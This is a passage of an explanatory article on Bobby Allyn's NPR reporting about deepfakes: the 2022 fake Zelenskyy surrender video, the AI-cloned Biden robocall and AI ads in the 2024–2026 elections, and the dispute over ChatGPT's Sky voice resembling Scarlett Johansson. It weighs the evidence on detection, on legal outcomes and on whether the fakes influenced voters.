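# Bobby Allyn's NPR reporting on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI election misinformation

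## Bobby Allyn's beat and the fake Zelenskyy video of March 2022

Bobby Allyn is a technology correspondent for NPR, the US public radio network. He works from Los Angeles and covers large technology companies, social media, artificial intelligence, surveillance and technology lawsuits, according to *Bobby Allyn*, his NPR biography on the site of the Florida station WUWF. Earlier, he covered criminal justice for WHYY in Philadelphia and worked at newspapers in Portland and Nashville. AI is only part of his beat. In early 2023 he reported on the company behind an AI photo app, then a Microsoft chatbot that berated its users, and then the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, according to WNYC's *Bobby Allyn*, which lists his stories.

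NPR's member stations republish its stories on their own sites, so the copies of Allyn's report on the Zelenskyy video at Connecticut Public (2022), Michigan Public and elsewhere are all the same report. Because he writes news, most of the warnings in his stories come from the people he interviews. His own view shows mainly in whom he interviews and what he puts first in a story.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. For a face swap, the maker trains a neural network on many pictures of the target. The network is a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its output resembles those pictures. It then redraws the target's face over an actor's, frame by frame, keeping the actor's expressions. A lip-sync fake starts from real footage of the target, and the network redraws only the mouth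 to fit a new soundtrack. A voice clone is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice, produced by a network that learns the voice from recordings and can then speak new words in it.

Making a deepfake once took some labour. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, describe a reporter who used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to get a semi-realistic face swap. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake*, estimated that perhaps only a few dozen people at the time could make a truly convincing one.

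### What happened on 16 March 2022

Allyn's story, which Michigan Public carried under the title *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*, appeared the same day as the video, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the roughly one-minute video, a figure resembling President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Taran (2026), in *States and disinformation*, quotes the opening as "I have decided to return Donbas", the eastern region that Russia was fighting for. The figure then advised everyone to go home to their families.

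The video was a poor fake. Allyn called the lip-sync passable but reported that viewers quickly noticed a wrong accent and a head and voice that were unconvincing on close inspection. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022) was harsher, noting that the eyelids snapped shut and open within the first three seconds, and that researchers had found the maker combined one image for the face with another for the background. The staging was also unconvincing because it imitated a press statement, while Zelenskyy's real wartime videos were informal.

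Accounts differ on whether the video itself aired on television. OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that it aired on a Ukrainian news channel. A picture caption in *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), does too, but the article under the caption mentions only text that hackers put on the screen.

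The best evidence is the station's own statement, which Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reproduces in translation. Ukraine 24 said that hackers had broken into its "running line", or scrolling ticker, and into the website called "Today". Thalen's *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* also reports that the video appeared on the website of Segodnya ("Today"), a tabloid newspaper, and that the live broadcast showed only text. Television viewers could therefore read the surrender message, while visitors to the website could watch the video. Allyn reported this correctly on the day, except that he described the website as the station's own, while the statement and Thalen name Segodnya.

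Zelenskyy answered almost at once, saying in the Telegram video that Allyn quotes, "We are defending our land, our children, our families." He also posted a denial on Facebook within minutes of the station's notice and called the fake a childish provocation, according to a *Wired* report by Tom Simonite that Mind Matters (2022) excerpts.

Allyn reported that officials at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter said they had removed the video for breaking their rules, but that Twitter would remove only copies posted to deceive people and leave up those posted to expose the fake. Hetzner and Kahn reproduce an example of this exception, a Twitter post by the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh. He as a rule never shares false content, but he shared this copy because another reporter had stamped a label on it. Meta, Facebook's owner, also told Hetzner and Kahn that it had alerted other platforms. Taran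 writes that the clip had drawn hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook by the time it came down, but he gives no source.

On VKontakte, a Russian social network resembling Facebook, users spread the message instead. Allyn's source for this was Roman Osadchuk of the Atlantic Council, whose own account for DFRLab adds that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had shared a video file that, according to its metadata, had been created only two hours before the upload. Osadchuk also reported that, after the denial, some Russian commenters decided Zelenskyy had posted the surrender himself in desperation and then changed his mind. Allyn wrote that it was not yet clear who had created the video, and in October 2023 researchers still could not point to significant evidence that the Russian government was behind the hack.

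### Farid's two predictions

Allyn built the story around two experts, and the headline came from one of them, Hany Farid. Farid, then a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, specialises in digital forensics, the examination of images and recordings for signs of tampering. He called the video the first of its kind that "really got some legs" and guessed that it was "the tip of the iceberg". He also said that it "casts a shadow on all content", because some viewers would wonder whether Zelenskyy was real the next time he appeared on television.

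Farid was right about the volume. Taran reported in May 2026 that Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation had counted 191 Russian information operations using AI-generated content since the start of 2025, with at least 84.5 million views in total. The centre is part of a government at war with Russia, its count covers AI content of every kind, and views don't show whether anyone was persuaded. But individual cases support the trend. During the Winter Olympics of February 2026, BBC Verify tracked a Russian-aligned network that took a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, president of the International Olympic Committee, and a few seconds in replaced her voice with a clone that insulted Ukrainian athletes.

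Farid's second prediction, about doubt, is harder to check. It is close to an idea that Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, the other expert in the story, mentioned by name: the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron coined the term for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake, because convincing fakes are known to exist. Their argument has an uncomfortable corollary, which is that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. A person caught on tape needs an audience that has heard such tapes can be forged. (Whether the excuse actually works is a question that later experiments took up.)

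The closest thing to a field test is *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023), a study led by John Twomey at University College Cork. The team searched Twitter for posts from January to the start of August 2022 that contained "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin", and collected 4,869 tweets. After discarding, among others, bare news links, duplicates, spam and posts in languages other than English, German and French, they sorted the remaining 1,231 by theme.

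In 60 of those tweets, users called real media fake, and in 11 they correctly spotted a deepfake. Another 85 expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war generally, and 155 theorized that world leaders had been replaced by deepfakes. Farid had predicted doubts about videos of Zelenskyy, but the main example is a genuine video of Vladimir Putin in which his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A glitch in the video caused this, but users took it as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding.

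I would not lean on the ratio of 60 to 11, though.

The search term skews the sample. People who believed the surrender video had no reason to type the word "deepfake", so they are missing from the data, as Twomey and colleagues acknowledge. The doubt also can't be attributed to this video alone. The busiest day in the early part of the data was 2 February, before the invasion, when spam and news of American and Ukrainian warnings produced 441 tweets. The tweets show ordinary users disbelieving real footage, which is the condition for a liar's dividend, but they don't show a liar profiting from that disbelief.

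The same study complicates the claim that the Zelenskyy video was the tip of the iceberg. It found that most of the deepfakes that circulated in the war's first months were jokes and satire, with Putin and Zelenskyy pasted into film scenes.

### Warning people in advance

Gregory thought the video "not very well done." He said it had spread slowly in the West because Ukrainian officials had warned of manipulated videos weeks earlier and Zelenskyy had quickly denied it. He worried about other places, where a fake might be just good enough to create doubt and nobody could easily challenge it.

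IMI's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) reported that on 3 March, thirteen days before the video, the Centre for Countering Disinformation told Ukrainians to expect a fake Zelenskyy announcing surrender on television. Some people remembered the warning, and Twomey and colleagues found 36 tweets that treated the video as something expected. Another 109 appraised the technology, often to mock its quality. Officials had said the fake would be nearly indistinguishable from real video, and several users complained that this one fell short.

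It is impossible to tell from a single case how much the warning achieved, especially when the video was also bad, the denial came within minutes and the platforms acted the same day. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Hetzner and Kahn that the fake was unconvincing and Zelenskyy could reply quickly, an explanation that doesn't depend on the advance warning. In the same article, Shane Huntley, who ran Google's Threat Analysis Group, was optimistic that people may be "pretty aware" of how easily video can be faked. Allyn's story includes no similarly optimistic source. He credits the defence through Gregory's comments, but his framing, visible in the headline and most of the quotations, emphasises danger.

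Warnings can also make people doubt real media. Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training made people better at recognising fakes but cut their ability to recognise real media by 9%. They saw similar doubt in the tweets. Ukraine's government had published openly artificial videos, including a computer-generated bombing of Paris, and some users responded that it might have faked its other evidence too. Twomey and colleagues advise governments that depend on public trust to avoid using deepfakes in their messaging.

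There is still a good case for warnings like the one Ukraine gave on 3 March. It named one false message, so viewers who heeded it had one claim to disbelieve, whereas a general lesson that video can be faked gives people a reason to doubt everything, including the denial.

This evidence leaves Gregory's fear about other countries largely untested, because Twomey and colleagues left out Russian and Ukrainian tweets and their sample is mostly English. Snopes repeated the usual advice to check where a video came from, but the hackers had undermined that check by planting theirs on a real news site. The fake failed partly because Zelenskyy still controlled his own channels and had a vast audience watching them. Few targets share these advantages, and a mayor or a local candidate would have had neither.

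### Detection since 2022

In March 2022 an attentive viewer could spot the fake by eye, but Farid no longer thinks that works. In a lecture at Berkeley in spring 2026, he showed students how the fakes had changed from war to war, according to a *New York Times* profile excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026). Fakes from the war in Ukraine had discoloured explosions and misshapen buildings. Those from Gaza were much better, and by the start of the Iran war short AI clips were essentially indistinguishable from real video. Farid had begun to fail his own tests and said "I feel like I'm going blind," according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities*, which drew on the same profile.

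In July, by then a professor at Dartmouth College, he said on the radio programme *Here & Now* that he no longer trusted his own eyes, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The description attached to Iowa Public Radio's copy of the item, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), adds that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created to spot them. That is the programme's one-line paraphrase, and it seems to conflict with what he had told the *Times* a few weeks before, that he could still solve almost any case. Both can be true, because a particular tool may fail while a specialist with several methods and enough time succeeds.

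Farid puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and says that within 20 minutes "the whole ballgame's basically over". An investigation that takes a day may satisfy a court, but it does little for people who have already seen the clip.

Farid explained his method in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. He looks for traces that many AI generators leave behind and that survive when someone compresses or resizes the file. He then builds a measurement for each trace, so that he can tell a judge what he found instead of reporting a computer's verdict. The measurements must rarely flag genuine footage as fake, or people will ignore them. Farid has a commercial stake, since his company, GetReal, sells a product that checks live video calls. His pessimism about the naked eye helps its business, but it is also consistent with a view he held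 before the company existed. In 2019, Chesney and Citron quoted him as saying that forensic technology able to tell real from fake conclusively was "decades away".

*What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026) reports that researchers found structured training can dramatically improve people's ability to identify AI-made faces. However, a still face is easier to study than a short clip in a moving feed, and the 9% loss in the earlier experiment is a reason to ask how such training affects people's trust in real faces. Farid's estimates have meanwhile grown bleaker. By October 2026, he estimated that half of widely viewed internet content was fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That estimate includes far more than deepfakes of real people.

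He is more hopeful about detecting fakes in live calls than in finished recordings. An impostor on a video call has to generate the fake in real time, and five seconds of it give detection software hundreds of frames to examine. Someone making a recording can work on it all day and release it only when it looks right. The Zelenskyy video was made in advance, but its maker released it with errors in the eyelids.

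## The fake Biden robocall and AI in elections, 2024 to 2026

Allyn's colleagues Tamara Keith, Miles Parks and Shannon Bond reported NPR's stories on the fake Biden robocall. According to WNYC's list of his work, Allyn was covering technology layoffs, Reddit's share sale and Apple's abandoned car project in those weeks. He came to the subject in January 2025, when he shared a byline on a story about Meta's decision to end fact-checking.

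### How the call reached voters

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It opened with one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". In the text Poynter (2024) printed, the voice then asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and told them that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The word "save" implied, without quite stating, that a person who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November.

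Biden wasn't on the ballot because the Democratic Party was in a dispute with the state, so his supporters were asking people to write in his name. The robocall's caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, who ran a political fundraising group behind that effort. She was at dinner when she saw ten missed calls, according to Keith in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*. She called one of the numbers back, and a woman told her that Joe Biden had phoned. The state attorney general's office soon announced an investigation and said the voice appeared to be artificially generated, according to WHYY's *New Hampshire is investigating a robocall*.

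Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and picked Sullivan's number. He paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter thought Kramer worked for Biden, according to Associated Press interviews in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024). Carpenter said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported. Researchers believe he used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs banned the account involved, according to Bond's *AI fakes raise election risks* for Michigan Public.

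In early February the attorney general traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas telemarketing company, and to a man named Walter Monk. Investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people had received them, Parks reported in *What a robocall of Biden's AI-generated voice could mean*. Life Corporation had passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the public telephone network.

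To help expose false numbers, federal rules require phone companies to use digital certificates to vouch for the numbers their customers display. Lingo gave these calls an A, the highest grade, although the number they displayed was false. An A means that the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, but Lingo had not independently checked the number. It relied on Life's assurances, its own earlier research into Life and their 16 years of doing business, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024).

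Kramer estimated that he had spent about $500. On the attorney general's figures, that is between two and ten cents for each person reached.

### Fines, an acquittal and a default judgment

On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal under existing law. But the $6 million fine it ordered against Kramer on 26 September 2024 was for violating a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which concerns false caller numbers. Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist and still displayed Sullivan's number. The FCC had also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, according to NPR's *A political consultant faces charges and fines for Biden deepfake robocalls* (2024). Lingo settled for $1 million in August and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

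New Hampshire's criminal case went worse for the authorities. In May 2024 the state announced that Kramer had been indicted in four counties on 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 charges of impersonating a candidate. By the time of the trial there were 11 of each, and a jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

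Kramer never denied organising the calls. He testified that he meant them as a warning about AI, and he had told Ramer the same in February 2024. He said then that he expected campaigns to misuse the technology, that regulators were moving too slowly, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He picked the Sunday before the primary because even people with little interest in politics would be paying attention. He disputed that he had suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate.

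The timing weakens this defence. Kramer said he had planned to stay silent until after the South Carolina primary, a month later, and spoke up only because Carpenter had gone to NBC News. Anyone who believed the call would have learned the truth from him long after the vote. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, although Phillips's campaign denied any involvement and Kramer said he had acted alone. Biden's wide margin shows that the call didn't change the result, but some people may still have stayed home. If Kramer did plan to reveal himself, though, that fits a publicity stunt better than an ordinary attempt to suppress votes. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the acquittal doesn't show whether the jurors believed him.

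Kramer lost a separate civil case, which the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters had brought in March 2024. A federal court found for them on all four claims, including one under the Voting Rights Act, awarded the three voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from similar calls in any US election. The League's lawyers called the ruling a critical precedent. That seems generous, because Kramer never appeared in court and the judge ruled by default, without hearing a defence. Two of the companies he had used, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, accepted in a settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to another League statement.

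### The technology companies' accord

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the calls, a group of technology companies announced an agreement on deceptive AI in elections. The signatories included makers of AI tools such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Adobe and ElevenLabs, and big platform companies such as Meta, Google, TikTok and X. They promised to develop ways to watermark, detect and label realistic AI content, to assess their own models for possible misuse, and to support public education about AI.

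The tech companies did not promise to ban deceptive election content, and their pledge did not specify how anyone would enforce the commitments. Bond (2024) reported in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* that most of the pledge described work already under way, and that OpenAI had launched a new video generator the day before.

The accord probably wouldn't have stopped the robocall. A phone call has nowhere to show the kind of label a platform can put on a post, and labelling of AI audio was at an early stage. Meta's rules on manipulated media didn't cover audio fakes, a gap that its own oversight board criticised that same month. Among the signatories, ElevenLabs had the best chance to intervene, but it banned the account after the calls had gone out. Researchers at New York University objected more broadly, arguing that the main technological threat to the year's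 elections was the spread of false and hateful content on social media, regardless of who or what had made it.

Meta then loosened its controls on the spread of misinformation. In January 2025 it announced that it would stop working with outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on "community notes", which users write and rate. It would also cut back automated enforcement, except for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Allyn is the third of three reporters named on NPR's story, *Meta says it will end fact checking* (Huo, Bond and Allyn, 2025), and nothing in it can be credited to him alone.

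The story reports Mark Zuckerberg's reason, that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", and their reply that Meta had valued their independence until that morning. Kate Starbird, a disinformation researcher at the University of Washington, points out that users writing notes on X, whose system Meta planned to copy, often cited professional fact-checkers' work. If fact-checking organisations shrink after losing Meta's money, volunteers will have less of that work to cite.

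Ending fact-checking didn't break the accord, which dealt with AI content and was aimed at the 2024 elections. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Meta and X were still labelling some AI content in March 2026. The AI companies' own safeguards remained patchy. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. This is only indirect evidence about the detection work the companies had promised, because a general chatbot isn't a purpose-built detector.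 The finding in Ahmed's title, that the models would still make fake election images, bears more directly on the promise to assess models for misuse. Leading AI companies also set up election "war rooms" for the November vote, which *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) calls "an old playbook".

### Did fakes matter in 2024?

NPR's early coverage included some dire predictions. Joe Kiniry, chief scientist of an election technology company, told Parks that "it's going to be awful" and that science fiction could not match what the next year would bring. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute expected AI callers that could hold a live conversation and give voters false information about their polling place. He worried most about mayoral races, where few reporters are left to check for fakes. Election officials were calmer, and the federal agency responsible for election security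 thought AI would probably amplify existing risks without adding new ones.

The officials' forecast proved more accurate. After the election, PolitiFact concluded that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and that AI had not driven major falsehoods in the campaign's last weeks, such as the story about immigrants eating pets.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to put numbers on this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took all 78 cases in a database that *Wired* magazine had compiled of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, and sorted them by whether someone intended to deceive. A fake of a candidate saying something he or she never said counted as deceptive. Parody didn't, and neither did a chatbot's honest mistake or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. Exactly half,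 39, showed no deceptive intent. (The essay at first described most of the uses as non-deceptive and later corrected this.)

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context, were seven times as common in the US election as AI-generated content. They argue that misinformation is limited more by demand than by supply. In their view, people accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and the stories rarely persuade anyone else, so a larger supply mostly reaches the same partisans.

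The robocall supports much of this argument. It was a single fixed recording, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have made it about as easily. Cheap mass calling predates voice cloning, and the FCC had already fined other political robocallers $10 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that many people would believe the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote, although the woman who spoke to Sullivan apparently believed Biden had called.

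Both the database and the cost comparison have limits. A database of known cases leaves out any fake that nobody caught, and this one also included at least one video that wasn't AI, which *Wired* had listed as AI although it used a hired actor. The cost comparison has little bearing on Lawson's scenario. A few hundred dollars is a modest price for one recording but would be prohibitive for each of thousands of different conversations in several languages, which is where AI would make a real difference. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that distribution is still the bottleneck, but it was not much of one at the prices Kramer paid.

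Bond returned to the subject that December in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024). Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had called the Zelenskyy video the tip of the iceberg, told her that the worst fear had been a "bombshell" fake released around election day. No such fake appeared. Much of the visible AI content was openly artificial, such as an Indonesian party's video of the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Farid said he didn't think AI fakes had changed the outcome of the American election, but he did think they had affected people's thinking.

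The first half of that judgment is easier to accept than the second. Farid worried that steady propaganda had worn people down until they "just started to give up". He may be right, but the story includes no measurement of this, and the one voter it describes in any detail, a trader in Jaipur who enjoyed AI memes mocking an opposition leader, said he had already made up his mind. Zeve Sanderson of New York University was more careful, telling Bond that researchers still lacked a rigorous picture of who had used AI at scale and for what.

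### The 2026 midterms

Two years later the best-known fakes came from the parties themselves. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, made an ad in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to read out his old social media posts in front of a state flag. He wrote the posts but never filmed the video. The ad also has him comment on them approvingly, saying "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a lower corner. The committee defended the ad by telling Reuters that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's "own words", but the approving comments were not his.

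The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, went further with a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, this video is plainly deceptive, while the Talarico ad is harder to classify. A county Republican committee in Virginia also released three AI-generated ads attacking the state's governor, which partly fulfils Lawson's prediction that the technology would reach local politics.

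Twenty-eight states had laws on AI in political ads by March 2026, most of them requiring disclosure, and there was no federal rule. But Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers don't seem to stop false ads from persuading people. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a report covered in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

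Spending on AI ads rose quickly. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI. In October the project's count was 220 ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and it considered even that figure almost certainly too low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). After the election, Deck (2026) drew on work by Poynter to report a total of $187 million, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. These totals overstate the money behind deepfakes because they include ads that used AI anywhere in production. They also measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, which were cheap to make but expensive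 to show, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected.

In March, strategists had told Reuters that such ads appeared to work. After the vote, NPR concluded otherwise in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race, and Democrats took both chambers of Congress. The Republican strategists in Javaid's story said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

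Election results alone aren't enough to support that verdict. Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, and an ad can cost a candidate votes in a race he still wins. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads. The results do rule out the strongest version of the fear, that whoever makes the most fakes wins.

Chatbots are another way for false election information to reach voters, though so far a fairly small one. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were right 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Even an error rate of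 one in twenty is high for a question like the date of an election.

The rumours of fraud on election day started without deepfakes. *After the Vote*, a report by the monitoring group Open Measures, found that thousands of accounts seized on reports of power outages and machine errors at polling places and claimed they were deliberate attempts to keep Republicans from voting. The rumours faded sharply after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the voting machines, but those didn't spread more widely online.

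## Scarlett Johansson and the ChatGPT voice called Sky

Four months after the New Hampshire robocall cloned Joe Biden's voice without his permission, Allyn reported on a harder case. OpenAI had asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she had declined. The company then demonstrated an assistant that many listeners thought sounded like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to someone else.

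### Allyn's reporting in May 2024

On 13 May OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, interpret facial expressions and sing on command. In a livestreamed demonstration, a man named Rocky told it he had an interview coming up at OpenAI. The voice joked that the company's name was vaguely familiar, laughed, and suggested he run a hand through his hair or "lean into the mad genius vibe".

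In *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT*, Allyn (2024) played this alongside clips from *Her*, a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with a computer operating system voiced by Johansson. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, and on launch day he posted the single word "her" on X. After a clip from the film, Allyn commented, "Sure does sound a lot like ChatGPT."

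He also interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who denied any link to the film and said she'd had to go and listen to Johansson's voice. She said the flirting was "not preset" and depended on how a user spoke to the model. That answer is in tension with an account in The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, told the *Post* that she and a film director had developed the assistant's personality, including a reply for users who asked it to be their girlfriend. The reply gently turns the user down, so it doesn't show that OpenAI scripted the flirting, but the company had clearly put thought into the character.

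Just before midnight on Sunday 19 May, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the Sky voice while it addressed "questions about how we chose the voices in ChatGPT". A spokeswoman would not say more.

Allyn explained in *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant* that he had contacted Johansson's representatives to find out what they thought of the resemblance. His story the next day, NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), revealed that her lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made Sky. Altman said the company had paused the voice "out of respect for Ms. Johansson". According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said it had agreed to do so "reluctantly", after the letters.

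### Two accounts of Sky's origin

By Johansson's account, Altman first approached her in 2023 and said her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy with AI. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before the GPT-4o launch, he asked her team whether she would reconsider, but the demonstration took place before they could talk. She said Sky's voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference.

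OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a longer timeline. The casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors, narrowed the list and presented its favourites to OpenAI, which chose five. The five actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman spoke to Johansson on 11 September about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. On 25 September all five voices, including Sky, went live in ChatGPT. OpenAI says Altman approached her again on 10 May 2024, three days before the launch, about a future additional voice.

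The two sides mostly agree about who contacted whom. If OpenAI's dates are right, the simplest version of the accusation, that the company found a substitute after Johansson refused, fails because it would have had only a week to find and record one before releasing Sky. Sky had been public for almost eight months before the demonstration. Allyn's stories report OpenAI's claim that it cast the other actress first, but they leave out the September launch, so a reader could easily have thought Sky was new.

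The timeline comes from OpenAI, but the *Post* checked important parts of it. Its reporters reviewed documents and listened to brief recordings from the actress's first voice test, and they thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. Jang said that Murati alone made the decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the process. This evidence calls for some caution because OpenAI supplied the documents and the agent spoke anonymously.

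Still, the *Post*'s headline is slightly overstated. Casting records can show how OpenAI found the actress, but not why it used Sky, out of five voices, for the demonstration, or what Altman meant by "her". Both choices came after Johansson had said no. Allyn noted that it was also unclear whether Altman had ever privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration.

Allyn was less neutral on air, where he told the host Steve Inskeep that the other actress "of course, does sound like Scarlett Johansson". The actress told the *Post* through her agent that Sky was "just my natural voice" and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

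### The Arizona State test

For NPR, Allyn then commissioned a voice analysis from the laboratory of Visar Berisha, who studies speech technology at Arizona State University. Berisha had already discussed GPT-4o with Allyn on air on 17 May, according to WNYC. The laboratory used audio from the demonstrations to compare Sky with the voices of around 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* reports the results.

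The laboratory used several AI models built to judge how similar voices are. Such models typically turn each recording into a long list of numbers. They are trained to produce similar lists for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar lists for different speakers, so the distance between two lists measures how alike the voices are. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than were the voices of 98% of the other actresses.

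A high similarity score isn't enough to prove copying. Two percent of 600 actresses is 12, so about a dozen were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her, and nobody has accused OpenAI of copying Hathaway.

The researchers also estimated the length of each voice's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords through the throat, mouth and nose. A longer tract resonates at lower frequencies, so software can estimate the length of tract that would produce a given sound, even if the voice is synthetic. The estimates for Sky and Johansson were identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tract length varies over a fairly narrow range among adult women and many unrelated people share the same length.

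But Sky's voice was slightly higher than Johansson's and slightly less breathy. Sky was also more expressive than Johansson in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". These differences don't rule out cloning, since a developer can raise a clone's pitch or make its delivery livelier.

The 98% figure is some evidence of a resemblance, because Altman had singled out Johansson before anyone ran a test, so the researchers didn't pick her from the list of 600 after seeing the results. If OpenAI had chosen an actress at random, the chance of Johansson ranking so high would have been about one in fifty. But OpenAI asked for warm, engaging voices, and Altman wanted Johansson because he thought hers would comfort people. Two searches guided by the same taste can lead to similar voices without any copying.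 The test therefore supports what listeners said they heard, but it can't distinguish imitation from a shared preference, and it isn't evidence of what Altman intended.

### Clones, soundalikes and Midler v. Ford

A clone is built from recordings of its target, while a soundalike is a different person whose voice resembles the target's, naturally or through effort. By OpenAI's account, Sky is a clone of an actress it hired, made with her consent, and she happens to be a soundalike for Johansson.

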